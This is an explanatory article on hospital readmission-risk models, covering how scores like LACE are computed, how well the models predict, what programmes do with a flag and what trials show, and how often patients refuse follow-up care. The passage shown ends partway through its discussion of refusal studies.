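# Hospital readmission-risk models and the patients who refuse the care that follows

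## What readmission models predict and what patients may refuse

A hospital readmission model is a rule or algorithm that uses hospital records to estimate how likely a patient is to return soon after going home. Hospitals flag patients whose estimate passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. Staff may then advise a longer stay or offer help at home, and the patient can decline either.

In *Predictive Modeling of Hospital Readmission*, a survey of the computing literature, Wang and Zhu (2021) describe a hypothetical patient whom a model rates as high risk and in need of further hospital care, but who feels fine and does not want it. They give this conflict one paragraph near the end of a long paper, and do not estimate how often it arises or how much it reduces a model's usefulness. Elsewhere they suggest that patients on low incomes may be less willing to continue treatment after discharge.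 They treat that mainly as a gap in the data, although a hospital can act on a model's rating only if the patient agrees.

### The 30-day window and the money behind it

A readmission is an unplanned return to hospital within a set time, usually 30 days, of discharge from an earlier stay, called the index admission. If a patient goes home on 1 March, an emergency return on 20 March counts as a readmission, but one on 10 April does not. Scheduled returns, such as for the next round of chemotherapy, do not count.

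The 30-day window is a convention, which van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (2010), in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death*, chose because an early bad outcome is more likely to be related to the stay or the way it ended, and so more likely to be fixable. Studies differ in which events they count within that window. van Walraven and colleagues counted deaths along with unplanned returns, since a patient who dies at home cannot come back and would otherwise look like a success. Najafi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV*, counted any further admission in one hospital's records. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, left out patients who came back within a day, because many of those are transfers or clerical errors.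 These differences alone make comparisons between published models rough.

Hospitals became more interested in predicting readmissions once these began to cost them money. Medicare, the US federal insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, cuts payments to hospitals with more readmissions than expected. It does this through the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP), created by the Affordable Care Act of 2010. A review of one prediction tool, *LACE Index to Predict the High Risk of 30-Day Readmission*, gives the official estimate of spending on readmissions as $17 billion a year. Wang and Zhu report that 83% of the 3,129 general hospitals in the programme's evaluation were penalised. Nurse visits and follow-up calls cost too much to give to everybody, and most patients would not be readmitted even without them, so hospitals can use predictions made before discharge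 to decide who gets them.

### Scoring one patient

The LACE index, one of the best-known models, is named for its only four inputs: length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidity (the patient's other illnesses) and emergency department visits. Van Walraven and colleagues built it from the records of 4,812 adults who went home from 11 hospitals in Ontario. It measures comorbidity with the Charlson index, a standard list that assigns points to illnesses, such as 2 for heart failure and 1 for diabetes without complications.

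An invented patient, a woman of 74, has both of those conditions. She came in as an emergency five days ago and had visited the emergency department twice in the six months before that. She feels better and would like to go home today, but her doctors would like her to stay two more days.

| Input | How LACE awards points | The invented patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Under 1 day 0; 1, 2 or 3 days 1 point per day; 4–6 days 4; 7–13 days 5; 14 days or more 7 | 5 days | 4 |
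| Acuity | Emergency admission 3, otherwise 0 | Emergency | 3 |
| Comorbidity | Charlson score up to 3 counts as it stands; 4 or more 5 | Charlson score 3 | 3 |
| Emergency visits, previous six months | 1 per visit, up to 4 | 2 visits | 2 |
| Total | 0 to 19 | | 12 |

Twelve points correspond to an expected 17.0% chance of death or an unplanned return within 30 days. Her age does not enter into it.

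The points come from a logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. It gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weighted values and bends the total onto a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers started from 48 variables and only four earned a place; age, living alone and the number of medicines all dropped out. They then divided each weight by the smallest one and rounded to get whole points. The risk for a given score follows from

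risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

where the published risks imply that a is about −3.89 and b about 0.192. For a score of 12 the sum a + b × score comes to −1.59, which gives 17%. Each further point multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by about 1.2.

Whether 17% counts as high risk depends on the threshold. *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients*, a study of 127,550 patients in Singapore, treated a LACE score of 10 or more as high risk. Of the high scorers, 18.4% had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, against 4.9% of everyone else. The score does help identify patients at higher risk, but about four in five of those it flagged were not readmitted in that time. The lower-scoring group was more than five times as large and had more readmissions in total, roughly 5,200 against 3,700. Other hospitals set the threshold by rank. Cleveland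 Clinic's *Model Reliably Predicts Risk of Hospital Readmissions* (2022) describes an in-house model that combines 18 items from the record into a score from 1 to 100, where anything above 40 marks the top 5% of patients at risk.

The hypothetical patient would be flagged in the Singapore study. She thinks she will be fine at home, and her score implies odds of nearly five to one that she will avoid readmission for the next 30 days.

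### How good the predictions are

The usual measure of a readmission model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), also called the C statistic. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who was not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When van Walraven and colleagues tested the LACE model on a million Ontario patients, it scored 0.684, meaning it ranked about two in three such pairs correctly.

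Newer models use far more of the record, and many can also learn how inputs interact. Plain logistic regression adds up the effect of each input separately. Boosted decision trees are a machine-learning method that builds hundreds of small branching rules, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They can detect that a certain drug matters only in patients with failing kidneys, without anyone specifying that combination in advance. The gain is modest. On 422,622 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database from a single US medical centre, Najafi and colleagues got 0.70 to 0.72 from logistic regression and 0.74 from the best boosted trees.

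Language models can predict readmission from free-text notes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, trained NYUTron on 7.25 million notes from a New York hospital system, then trained it further to predict readmission from doctors' discharge notes. Its AUC was 0.799, about 0.05 higher than that of boosted trees given only the LACE inputs. In a side test of only 20 cases, it identified 82% of readmissions, compared with 50% for the median of six physicians at the same false-alarm rate. A later paper from the same group, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that language models did poorly on readmission and three other hospital tasks without task-specific training, and that training on labelled cases helped.

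Models can score well without notes. Waxler and colleagues, most of them at the records company Epic, trained a model called Comet on coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results, from 118 million patients. Comet generates many possible futures for a patient and estimates the risk of readmission as the share of those futures that contain one. It scored 0.770 on 10,000 discharges, compared with 0.717 for the best model trained specifically to predict readmission. In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) connected a language model to coded records and scored 0.81 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.78 for boosted trees.

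It is less clear how well a general language model predicts readmission without training for the task. Shin and Kim got scores between 0.50 and 0.53, close to chance, but they tested two models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The differences reported in *MedJev* (2026) imply a score of about 0.65 for the newer Qwen3.5-9B, not far below the 0.68 of boosted trees trained for the task. The older models' poor results are probably weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do.

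Published figures for single diseases vary widely. *Predicting Readmission Among High-Risk Discharged Patients Using a Machine Learning Model* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) covers six high-risk disease groups at a Seoul hospital and reports only 0.62 with first-day data and 0.64 with data from the whole stay. A meta-analysis, *AI/ML driven prediction of COPD exacerbations and readmissions*, pooled four studies of chronic lung disease and found 0.73. For heart failure, *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning Models for Heart Failure Readmission* gives a median of 0.82 across 14 models, ranging from 0.70 to 0.95. The top of that range deserves some suspicion. Wang and Zhu mention a diabetes model that reached 0.974, when other studies usually report about 0.7, and suggest that its data were unusually well balanced, with 11.2% of patients readmitted. That explanation is hard to accept, because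 the MIMIC-IV cohort was more balanced, with 20.1% of admissions leading to a readmission, and the best model there still got 0.74.

Most of these figures also come from the hospitals or databases that supplied the training data. A version of the Shin and Kim model fell from 0.80 to 0.64 when they applied it, without retraining, to a separate set of records. A 12-item Swiss score for internal medicine patients also did worse outside the two hospitals whose records were used to build it. Its AUC dropped from 0.688 to 0.605 at another hospital, according to *External validation of the PAR-Risk Score to assess potentially avoidable hospital readmission* (Higi, Lisibach and colleagues, 2021).

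The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so a model that doubled every patient's predicted risk would keep the same AUC. In the Swiss study's high-risk group, the predicted readmission rate was 15.9%, but the actual rate was 7.5%. A doctor who quoted the score to a reluctant patient in that group would have roughly doubled the actual risk.

### The right to refuse

In the United States, Britain and many other countries, an adult with decision-making capacity may refuse medical care, including care that would keep them alive, and may leave the hospital. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice about one's own care. It is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. A man confused by fever on Monday may have capacity on Wednesday, and a woman who can no longer manage her bank account may still be able to decide whether to accept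 a home nurse. The law generally presumes that adults have capacity, so anyone who doubts it has the burden of proof. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision is not enough to show that a person lacks capacity.

The right to refuse care has limits. When a patient lacks capacity, someone else decides, guided by what the patient would have wanted or by the patient's best interests. Mental health and infectious disease laws also permit detention in narrow circumstances.

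Leaving hospital before the treating clinicians recommend it is called discharge against medical advice (AMA), though some clinicians prefer the term patient-directed discharge. Wang and Zhu note that people who leave this way return to hospital more often. A patient who stays until her doctors recommend discharge and then turns away the visiting nurse has also refused care, but her record will show an ordinary discharge.

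A readmission score has no bearing on a patient's capacity to decide, since none of the four LACE inputs measures understanding. The score can still be useful in the conversation, because a patient cannot weigh a risk that nobody has told her about. If the hypothetical patient can explain in her own words what a 17% risk means, what the two extra days are for and why she would rather be at home, her doctors have little ground for overruling her.

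### Risk, benefit and what the patient wants

Her score of 12 describes how often patients with similar records died or returned to hospital. LACE cannot support the doctors' claim that two more days in hospital will lower her risk. If she goes home today, after five days, her expected risk is 17.0%. If she takes their advice and leaves on day seven, her stay counts for 5 points instead of 4, which raises her total to 13 and her expected risk to 19.8%. LACE adds points for a longer stay because sicker patients tend to stay longer, so the increase doesn't show that the extra days would harm her or fail to help.

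In symbols, the model estimates P(return | record). The benefit of extra care is a difference between two such probabilities:

benefit = P(return | record, no extra care) − P(return | record, extra care)

Suppose a model gives two patients the same 17% risk of readmission. One has previously gone home with a muddled list of tablets, and a nurse's visit would lower the risk to 9%. The other has advanced cancer, and the same visit would lower it only to 16%. Both patients get the same flag, even though the visit would reduce the first patient's risk by eight percentage points and the second's by one.

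A higher AUC does not show that a model identifies preventable readmissions, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients by their risk of returning, whatever the reason. The live trial of NYUTron did not change patients' care, so it could test the model's forecasts but not whether using them prevents readmissions. In 2010, van Walraven and colleagues wrote that further research would have to show whether scoring patients with LACE changes their care or outcomes. The Swiss score predicts only "potentially avoidable" readmissions, which seems closer to predicting what care could prevent. However, software assigns that label by searching past records for unplanned returns related to the original diagnosis, which cannot establish that a given visit or phone call would have averted any of them.

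Even if two more days in hospital would cut the invented patient's risk of readmission from 17% to 14%, that would not settle whether she should stay. She would be giving up two days at home for a three-in-a-hundred chance of avoiding readmission. She may have a husband with dementia at home, or she may just sleep badly on the ward. Another patient with the same record and the same expected benefit might be glad to stay. A model that uses only diagnoses, drugs and past visits cannot distinguish between the two women.

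## How a risk score becomes an offer of care, and whether that care helps

A readmission score leads to an offer of care only if a member of staff sees it, judges it high enough to matter and makes the offer. Three American hospital groups have described these steps in detail. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes the model that Duke University Health System runs at its three hospitals in North Carolina. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which both insures and treats its patients, runs another at 21 hospitals, and *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) measured what happened after its launch. McWilliams, Roberge and colleagues, in *Aiming to Improve Readmissions Through InteGrated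 Hospital Transitions (AIRTIGHT)*, tested a model-based programme in a randomised trial at two hospitals in Charlotte, North Carolina.

### From score to offer

A model that runs at discharge can use data from the whole stay, including its length, which LACE requires. Flaks-Manov, Topaz and colleagues (2019) warn in *Identifying patients at highest-risk* that by then there may be too little time to arrange anything, because programmes that reduce readmissions often start on the ward. Duke's earlier tool produced scores only after patients had left. Since November 2017, Duke has used a model from the records company Epic that recalculates each patient's risk every four hours. Kaiser's model runs at six each morning, and the score on the day of discharge determines who gets help. The Charlotte hospitals scored patients daily, and the trial included those who passed the threshold in their first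 72 hours. Gallagher and colleagues note that models often predict less well before discharge, though the loss can be small, as it was in the Seoul study by Oh and colleagues.

Hospitals set the threshold for offering care largely according to staffing. Duke's doctors and case managers (the staff who arrange what a patient needs after leaving) estimated that they could take preventive steps for about a quarter of the patients going home. Duke's hospitals therefore colour the top quarter of scores red, which at first meant scores above 21 on a scale of 0 to 100. Between 22% and 25% of the patients in red came back within 30 days. Kaiser's leaders also chose cut-offs to match their staffing. Patients with a predicted risk of readmission or death of at least 25% are listed for follow-up calls, and those at 45% or above for more intensive telephone contact. The 25% cut-off covered 19.5% of discharges.

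Whether a patient is flagged therefore depends partly on the hospital. If Duke hired more case managers, it could lower its threshold and flag more people whose health had not changed. If Kaiser's model gave the invented patient the same 17% risk as LACE, Kaiser would not put her on its list, although her LACE score of 12 would count as high risk in the Singapore study. A doctor who tells her that she is "high risk" should also give her the number.

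Staff can also add patients by hand. Kaiser's ward teams could do this for reasons the record captures poorly, such as homelessness, and they added 2,924 of 221,400 low-risk patients over 18 months.

At Duke the score appears as a coloured column on the work lists of doctors and case managers, who are supposed to discuss every patient marked in red. In Charlotte a program emailed two nurses a list of newly eligible patients each weekday. *Effect of a Real-Time Risk Score on 30-day Readmission Reduction in Singapore* (2021) describes a daily list of high-risk patients at Ng Teng Fong General Hospital that goes to ward doctors, nurses, case managers, the emergency department and the teams who follow patients after discharge. These lists are all for staff, and the accounts from Duke, Kaiser and Charlotte do not mention showing patients their scores.

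Patients may hear about the programme late. In Charlotte, a nurse tried to reach them before discharge with an invitation and a pamphlet. Kaiser's case managers phoned patients up to three times after they had gone home, and closed the referral if those calls failed. Of the flagged patients with tracking data, 35.7% enrolled at Kaiser and 25.2% took part in Charlotte. The rest include both people who declined and people nobody reached.

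### What staff offer

The least demanding form of care for the patient is a phone call. Duke's call centre phones within 48 hours of discharge, and its ward staff may also book a clinic visit within seven days and have a pharmacist check the patient's medicines before discharge. Kaiser patients who enrolled had between five and six recorded contacts over 30 days, mostly by telephone. Some programmes add automated monitoring, in which the patient reports symptoms daily and a nurse responds to worrying answers.

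Home visits require more of the patient, who has to let a stranger into the house. In Charlotte, a paramedic could visit and connect the patient to a clinician by video. The Camden Coalition, a non-profit group in one of the poorest cities in New Jersey, provides much more help. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, report that the Coalition's nurses, social workers and community health workers made an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 calls per patient. They also went with patients to medical appointments and helped them apply for benefits. Half of the patients stayed with the programme for three months or more.

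Home health care is nursing or therapy that a clinician orders for someone at home, and it can involve regular visits for weeks. Care in a nursing facility requires the patient to live there for a time, and the readmission trials provide little evidence about it. The Charlotte programme served only people going home, so the researchers excluded patients bound for a nursing facility, who accounted for 34.6% of the exclusions. Their results therefore cannot show whether a facility would lower a flagged patient's risk.

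### Whether a flag changes the length of stay

A longer hospital stay, the offer in Wang and Zhu's example, is the most intrusive. Duke's published list of responses to a high score does not include it. Gallagher and colleagues did not examine length of stay, but the other two groups did.

At Kaiser, the programme's launch was associated with a 12.1-hour drop in the average length of the index admission among medium- and high-risk patients (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 13.4). Doctors may be more willing to discharge a patient who they know will get a follow-up call, but Marafino and colleagues did not test that explanation. In Charlotte, the median stay was four days for patients referred to the programme and three for the rest, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.14).

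Models that predict readiness for discharge also seem to shorten stays. In *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network*, Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2023) describe a tool they built to estimate each morning which patients at seven Connecticut hospitals could leave within 24 or 48 hours. The average stay fell by 0.67 days after staff began to use it. They expected the hospitals to gain $55 million to $72 million a year, which gives hospitals a financial reason to use such tools for earlier discharge.

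A risk estimate has a more obvious use in intensive care, where doctors decide daily who can safely move to an ordinary ward. *Readmissions and Death after ICU Discharge* describes the trade-off in timing that move. A day in intensive care costs two to three times as much as a day on a ward, and a long stay exposes the patient to complications and keeps a bed from someone else. If the patient leaves too early, ward staff may notice too late that she is getting worse. *Towards a decision support tool for intensive care discharge* proposes an algorithm that would alert doctors to patients who are clearly ready to leave, with predictions of death and readmission to help with harder cases. Both papers develop models from past records, and neither measures whether using the models changed any patient's stay.

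The link between a high readmission score and a longer stay is therefore assumed, both in intensive care and on ordinary wards. Past records also don't show whether staying longer would help. *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data* (2026) found that readmitted patients had shorter first stays on average. But within the same diagnosis-related group, a billing category for similar cases, patients who stayed longer were more likely to return. Some patients may have gone home too soon, but sicker patients also stay longer, so neither pattern shows the effect of two extra days. When a flagged patient refuses care in practice, it is more likely to be a phone call or a home visit than another night in hospital.

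### What the programmes achieve

Some programmes choose patients with a model and others use simple criteria. The Camden Coalition looked for adults with another hospital admission in the previous six months, at least two chronic conditions and at least two further difficulties, such as homelessness or a lack of social support. At two community hospitals in Oregon, the programme in *A Comprehensive Hospital-Based Intervention to Reduce Readmissions for Chronically Ill Patients* (2014) selected people whose main diagnosis was heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, tested a model called PRISM in Welsh general practices. PRISM predicts any emergency admission in the coming year, so it is not strictly a readmission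 model. Kaiser has also tested its calls in a randomised trial of lower-risk patients, reported in *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*.

| Programme | How staff chose patients | Design | Main result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte (McWilliams and colleagues) | Model with 71 variables | Randomised trial, 1,876 patients | Readmitted within 30 days: 15.2% with referral, 16.3% without; risk ratio 0.93 (0.76 to 1.15) |
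| Kaiser, higher risk (Marafino and colleagues) | Model with 5 variables | Observational, 1.5 million discharges | Odds ratio for 30-day readmission 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) |
| Kaiser, lower risk (*Expanding care coordination*) | Two models, one of risk and one of expected benefit | Randomised trial, 9,959 patients | Readmitted within 30 days: 7.7% with referral, 8.2% without; risk ratio 0.94 (0.82 to 1.07) |
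| Singapore (*Effect of a Real-Time Risk Score*) | Machine-learning model | Before and after | 30-day readmission 11.7% in 2017, 10.1% in 2019 (P < 0.01) |
| Wales (Snooks and colleagues) | Model with 37 variables | Randomised by groups of practices, 230,099 people | Emergency admissions up about 1% (1.0% to 1.3%) |
| Camden (Finkelstein and colleagues) | Simple criteria | Randomised trial, 800 patients | Readmitted within 180 days: 62.3% with the programme, 61.7% without; adjusted difference 0.82 points (−5.97 to 7.61) |
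| Oregon (*A Comprehensive Hospital-Based Intervention*) | Diagnosis | Randomised trial, 512 patients | Readmissions per person in 30 days: 0.23 with the programme, 0.19 without; difference 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) |

None of the four randomised trials of patients leaving hospital showed a clear reduction in readmissions. In the Charlotte trial, researchers assigned 935 patients to be offered a transition service and 941 to usual care. The service gave patients 30 days of access to doctors, pharmacists, paramedics, social workers and mental health staff. Usual care already included follow-up recommendations, some phone calls and home health care for those who needed it, so the trial measured the effect of offering extra help. The confidence interval for the effect on readmissions ran from a 24% reduction to a 15% increase.

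That uncertainty comes largely from low uptake. The researchers had allowed for 10% of patients not taking part, but the actual figure was about 75%. The trial is decent evidence that offering the service did little at these hospitals, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the service itself. The researchers also excluded anyone who left hospital against medical advice, so the results leave out the people who refused care most openly. Duke also excluded these patients when it checked its model's accuracy.

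Low uptake cannot explain the Oregon result. Over 90% of eligible patients agreed to join the trial. Those in the programme averaged six sessions with a nurse coach, and 90% used the automated symptom line at least once. They came back to hospital at about the same rate as everyone else. One possible reason comes from the nurses' review of cases. The nurses could spot early when a patient was getting worse, but they could only contact the patient's own doctor, whose practice nearly always declined to see the patient that day or told the nurse to send the patient to the emergency department.

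The Oregon programme may still have saved lives. Among patients with COPD, 4 of 124 in the programme died within 90 days, against 15 of 131 in usual care (risk ratio 0.28, interval 0.10 to 0.83). Nurses had found many patients using inhalers wrongly or not at all, and corrected this. The counts are small, mortality was a secondary outcome, and heart failure patients showed no such difference, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is real, the programme's failure to prevent readmissions would be a poor reason for a patient to turn the nurse away.

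Camden also delivered most of the care it planned, and 95% of patients in the programme had at least three contacts with its staff. But the care was often late, and only 28% had both the home visit within five days and the medical appointment within seven that the Coalition aimed for. Over six months, patients in the programme returned to hospital at almost the same rate as the control group.

Finkelstein and colleagues also showed that, without a control group, the Coalition's programme would have appeared to reduce admissions. Admissions in the programme group fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after it, but the control group's admissions fell by a similar amount. People enter such a programme just after an unusually bad period, and the next period is usually better with or without the programme, an effect called regression to the mean.

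### Results that look better

The Singapore score has the most encouraging main result among the model-based programmes, but that result compares one year with another. Risk adjustment accounts for some changes in who was admitted, but it cannot separate the effect of the score from that of everything else the hospital changed between 2017 and 2019. Readmission rates can fall by that much without a score. McWilliams and colleagues note that the rate among US patients whose conditions fell outside the Medicare penalties dropped from 15.3% to 13.1% between 2007 and 2015, a larger fall than Singapore's. Duke's rate stayed flat during two years with the Epic model. *LACE Score-Based Risk Management Tool for Long-Term Home Care Patients* reports that the rate in a smaller programme in Taiwan fell from 25.3% to 14.0% after staff began contacting high-scoring patients within 72 hours of discharge.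 The confidence interval for that fall runs from 0.6 to 22.1 percentage points, and the study also compares different years.

The Kaiser evaluation is stronger. Marafino and colleagues compared how readmissions changed after each hospital launched the programme among patients above the 25% risk threshold and among those below it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed readmissions equally in both groups. They also compared patients just above the threshold with those just below it, because someone with a predicted risk of 25.5% is much like someone at 24.5%, but only the first goes on the list for calls. The estimated fall in readmissions was 2.5 percentage points (2.0 to 3.1) with the first method and 2.7 points (2.2 to 3.2) with the second. Because the two methods can go wrong in different ways, their agreement makes it fairly likely that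 the benefit is real.

The calls may not account for the whole 2.5-point fall. Only about a third of flagged patients enrolled, so the calls alone would have had to lower enrolled patients' risk by an average of about seven points, which seems a lot for a telephone programme. The hospitals standardised their discharge process at the same time, and that may have helped people who never took a call.

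Patients at the highest risk benefited least, if at all. Above the 45% threshold, the odds ratio was 0.97 (0.89 to 1.06). The plan called for more intensive contact with these patients, but they received about as many contacts as the medium-risk group. Across all flagged patients, the programme had no detectable effect on deaths within 30 days (odds ratio 1.00, 0.95 to 1.04). The comparison at the 25% threshold suggested a small reduction in deaths, though its interval only just excluded zero.

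Kaiser's later trial is the best check on these findings because it randomised patients to the same kind of help. It covered people below the 25% threshold whom a second model had identified as likely to benefit. The readmission rate was half a percentage point lower among patients referred for help, which would mean one fewer readmission per 200 referrals, but the interval includes no effect. The trial also shows again how much before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Readmissions among the lower-risk patients fell from 0.97 times the expected number before the trial to 0.79 times during it, but the two arms differed by only 6%, so most of that fall probably had other causes.

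### When a risk tool was followed by more hospital use

In Wales, 32 general practices started using PRISM in a random order, and each served as a comparison until it started. PRISM showed doctors which patients were most likely to need emergency care, and the doctors decided for themselves what to do. Snooks and colleagues found that emergency admissions rose by about 1%, emergency department visits by 3% and outpatient visits by 5%. Costs rose by £76 per person (£46 to £106). One possible reason is that doctors who look harder at high-risk patients find more problems to refer.

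The case that PRISM did harm is weaker than the narrow confidence intervals make it look. The percentages come from a logarithmic scale, which the researchers used because a few patients have very many admissions. Among the 0.5% of patients at highest risk, emergency admissions rose on that scale but fell slightly in ordinary units. The same was true of days in hospital for the whole sample. Practices also logged in only about eight times each on average, and they received the tool just as they had to start reviewing high-risk patients in return for extra payments. The trial does show that giving doctors a risk score without a defined service brought no visible benefit.

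In a 2026 trial, University of Pittsburgh researchers and a local insurer assigned 1,286 adults who had been in hospital with sepsis or a lung infection to usual care or to one of four kinds of remote monitoring. The university reports that none of the four reduced readmissions compared with usual care. Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, reports that monitored patients aged 65 and over had more readmissions and spent fewer days at home. Patients with sepsis had been the most promising subgroup in Charlotte, where 7.9% of those referred to the service returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 16.3% of the others. The two results could both be right, because the Charlotte service offered much more than monitoring, but McWilliams and colleagues had warned that their sepsis result might be due to chance.

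### How much benefit to expect

Evidence on individual offers is also mixed. Baecker, Meyers and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure*, followed 26,128 patients in Kaiser's Southern California region. Neither a home health visit within two days nor a case manager's call within a week was associated with fewer readmissions, and a clinic visit within a week had only a marginal association. *Association between transitional care in acute care hospitals and ambulatory care sensitive condition–related readmission* (2025) reports 30-day readmission rates among patients in Japan of 11.1% with transitional care and 12.0% without it, after weighting to make the groups comparable.

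Larger effects tend to appear where patients chose to take part. CHCS's *Ambulatory intensive multidisciplinary telehealth for high risk discharges* summarises a programme of weekly video visits, home nursing and home laboratory tests. Of its 191 participants, 18% returned within 30 days, compared with 31% of those who declined and 26% of other patients with similar risk scores. People who accept help may differ from those who refuse it in ways that affect their chance of returning, so neither comparison gives a reliable estimate of the programme's effect.

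Some randomised trials have reduced readmissions. McWilliams and colleagues cite one in Singapore, by Low and colleagues, that cut them by a third, though strict entry rules excluded 75% of patients and 30% of those eligible declined. The Oregon paper cites a review in which interventions were effective in 16 of 43 studies, with no single component consistently responsible. *Externally Validated Machine Learning Models for 30-/90-/180-Day Unplanned Readmission* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which decision support using electronic records reduced readmissions by about 17%. A well-run programme probably prevents a few readmissions for every hundred flagged patients, and many programmes probably prevent none. The method of choosing patients does not clearly explain this difference, since programmes using models and programmes using simple criteria have both failed.

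### What this means for a reluctant patient

Kaiser's result is among the better ones, with one fewer readmission for about every 40 flagged patients. About 11 of those 40 would return within 30 days without the programme, compared with about 10 with it. If calls lowered the invented patient's risk in the same proportion, the risk would fall from 17% to a little over 15%.

These figures average over everyone Kaiser flagged, including the majority who never enrolled. A patient deciding whether to accept wants to know the effect of taking part, which Marafino and colleagues estimated as a 3.8-point reduction (2.5 to 5.1) for patients near the threshold. The corresponding estimate in Charlotte was a 4.0-point reduction, with an interval from a 17-point reduction to a 9-point increase. Both estimates apply to people who enrol when invited, and someone who has already refused may gain more or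 less than they did.

When the average benefit is this small or this uncertain, a flag gives staff good reason to offer care but little reason to keep pressing a patient who declines it. The burden on the patient matters too. A phone call takes a few minutes of her time, so asking a second time is reasonable, particularly if she did not answer the first call. Staff have a stronger case when they can name something they would fix, such as an inhaler she is using wrongly. Two more days in hospital would be a much greater burden, and no evaluation shows that keeping flagged patients longer prevents readmissions. If her doctors want her to stay, they need a reason specific to her condition, such as a treatment she has not finished.

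## How often patients refuse the care offered, and why

Studies of care after discharge usually find that between a quarter and a half of patients turn it down. The rates are hard to compare because researchers offer different kinds of care and disagree about whether a patient who never answers the phone has refused. Many of the figures also come from trials, where patients may say no because they object to the questionnaires rather than the care.

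### A refusal rate from two American hospitals

The most useful figure for ordinary practice comes from *Higher 30-Day and 60-Day Readmissions Among Patients Who Refuse Post Acute Care* (2015), which covers medical patients aged 55 and over at two teaching hospitals, in Philadelphia and New York, between 2010 and 2012. Staff used two short screening tools, with four and six items, to find patients likely to do badly after discharge, and clinicians could add others. Case managers referred these patients for post-acute care, which is care ordered at discharge, such as home health care, rehabilitation or a stay in a nursing facility. Of the 495 patients the researchers could follow up, 139 (28%) refused it.

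Among those who accepted, 81% received home health care and 9% went to a nursing facility, so the 28% refusal rate probably reflects mostly refusals of visits at home. It is little evidence of how often patients refuse nursing facilities, which hospitals also recommend often. In U.S. News' survey *The Cost and Trust Factors Driving Patient Choice in Post-Acute Care* (2026), 38% of respondents said a nursing facility was recommended to them, and 51% said home health care was.

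The two hospitals offered post-acute care to 71% of the patients in the original study, compared with the roughly 30% of American inpatients who typically get a referral. The researchers thought the screening tools or the pressure to prevent readmissions might explain the high rate. A hospital that offers care to more patients by lowering the threshold on its readmission model should likewise expect more refusals, some from people who rightly think they can manage without it.

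Patients who refused care were in better shape than those who accepted it on nearly every measure. They were younger (68 on average, against 73), had spent less time in hospital (4.8 days against 7.5) and were less often in the two most severe illness categories (31% against 53%). They were also more likely to be married and to have private insurance. When researchers phoned one to two weeks after discharge, the patients who had refused reported less pain and less trouble with washing, housework and moving around.

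Even so, 29 of the 139 refusers (21%) were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 56 of the 356 acceptors (16%). Chance could easily produce a gap of that size (P = .17). When the researchers used logistic regression to compare refusers with acceptors in similar health, the odds ratio for readmission was 2.13 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.75). The abstract gives a different interval, apparently copied from the 60-day result. The raw counts give an odds ratio of only about 1.4. Adjustment raises it because the refusers were healthier than the acceptors and would normally have returned less often, but they returned slightly more often.

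Both the rate and the odds ratio warrant some caution. The researchers lacked complete follow-up for 223 of the 718 patients offered care, because they had died, withdrawn or could not be reached. One researcher later acquired equity in a company that commercialised some of the work, so the university required an independent statistician to complete the analysis.

### Patients who agree and then change their minds

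Some patients agree in hospital to follow-up care, then refuse it once they are home. The SWIFT trial (Social Work Intervention Focused on Transitions) offered people aged 65 and over up to two home visits and four phone calls from a social worker after they left a hospital in the Los Angeles area. *Investigating the Impact of Intervention Refusal on Hospital Readmission* (2017) reports that all 90 patients assigned to the visits had signed a consent form, but 28 (31%) then had no visit.

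Twelve of the 28 thought they did not need a visit, eight did not want one, and the social worker could not reach two. The other six had hoped to be assigned to usual care. They had joined only to help the hospital or the researchers, and thought the visits should go to someone who needed them. When the social workers asked further, six patients said a home health nurse was already due to come and they did not want another visitor. The 31% figure therefore overstates how many wanted to be left alone, since eight of the 28 were either unreachable or expecting professional help from elsewhere.

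Five of those who opted out were readmitted within 30 days, against four of those who received visits. The regression gave an odds ratio of 6.75, with an interval from 1.05 to 43.52. If a patient who accepts the visits has a 6.5% risk of readmission, roughly the rate in the trial, refusing them would raise that risk to 6.8% at the bottom of the interval and to 75% at the top. The data are compatible with this whole range, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

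Nine readmissions were too few for the regression, which estimated the separate effects of seven characteristics. A common rule of thumb is about ten events per characteristic. The model's odds ratio for cancer is 29.59, with an interval that reaches 435. The unadjusted odds ratio for opting out is about 3, and it would have been 2.4 if one of the five readmitted patients who had opted out had stayed at home.

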